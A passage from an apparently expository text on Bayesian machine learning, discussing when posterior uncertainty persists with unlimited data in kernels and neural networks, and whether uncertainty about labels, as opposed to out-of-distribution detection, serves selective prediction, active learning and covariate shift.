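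But the twentieth coefficient hardly affects the function near zero. Between −1 and 1, its term is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times the coefficient. With noise variance 0.02, reducing this coefficient's variance to half its prior value would take more than 10¹⁵ labels for inputs in that range, even if we already knew all the other coefficients. Predictions with the squared-exponential kernel can therefore remain uncertain outside the data for any realistic training set, although the uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

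The limit also requires the training inputs to fill a ball rather than lie on a thin surface. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, but all the training inputs lie on the horizontal axis. Even unlimited data along the axis leave a variance of 1 − exp(−h²) at height h above it, which is about 0.98 at h = 2. Image datasets in which some pixels are always black are a similar case.

### Unlimited data in neural networks

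A network with finitely many weights can also remain uncertain, because the labels may not determine all of the weights. Take a ReLU network

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, −x)

with standard normal weights and only positive training inputs. Unlimited data determine w₁ but provide no information about w₂, so the posterior variance at x = −1 is always 1. The posterior does not collapse to a point here, contrary to the general argument of Li and colleagues.

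The output of a finite network of tanh units is an analytic function of the input, so if two such networks agree throughout a small ball, they agree everywhere. In principle, unlimited data that fill a ball therefore remove disagreement between networks everywhere, provided some setting of the weights gives the true function. The weights may remain uncertain, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. With a realistic amount of noisy data, the disagreement may persist, as it does for the squared-exponential kernel.

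### When uncertainty about the answer is enough

A defender of Bayesian neural networks can accept that σ(f*) does not measure whether an input is OOD, but reply that users often need to know whether to trust the answer instead. Hofman and colleagues show in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the most useful kind of uncertainty depends on the task.

One such task is selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer some inputs. They prove that the best strategy is to answer the inputs with the lowest expected loss first. Under the model's own beliefs, the expected loss is its total uncertainty, which includes both ambiguity in the labels and disagreement between networks. A selective predictor should therefore decline a familiar digit that could equally well be a 4 or a 9, but answer an oddly drawn 7 that every plausible network classifies correctly. A perfect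 OOD detector would instead accept the familiar digit and reject the odd 7.

Active learning, in which a model chooses which examples a person should label next, also doesn't require OOD detection. Its purpose is to find examples whose labels would settle disagreements between plausible models. In Hofman and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits and medical images, the zero-one measure, which counts only disagreement about the most likely class, worked best for active learning, although it had done worst at OOD detection.

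The reply also covers prediction under covariate shift, where the input has changed but still has a correct answer. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to predict accurately on noisy photographs or scans from another hospital, not just flag them as different. If the model's prior knowledge holds for the shifted inputs, low uncertainty is appropriate. However, Hofman and colleagues caution that their result on selective prediction assumes the uncertainty values reflect the actual expected loss. On OOD inputs, the training labels may not provide a way to check this assumption.

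The defense of low uncertainty on novel inputs fails when none of the available labels is right. A digit classifier may be certain that a shoe is a 2, but the user needs to know that the image is not a digit. The defense also fails when the goal is to detect a change in the inputs, such as one caused by a faulty camera. The classifier may still label every image correctly and with justified confidence, so its uncertainty about the labels would not alert the operator to the fault.
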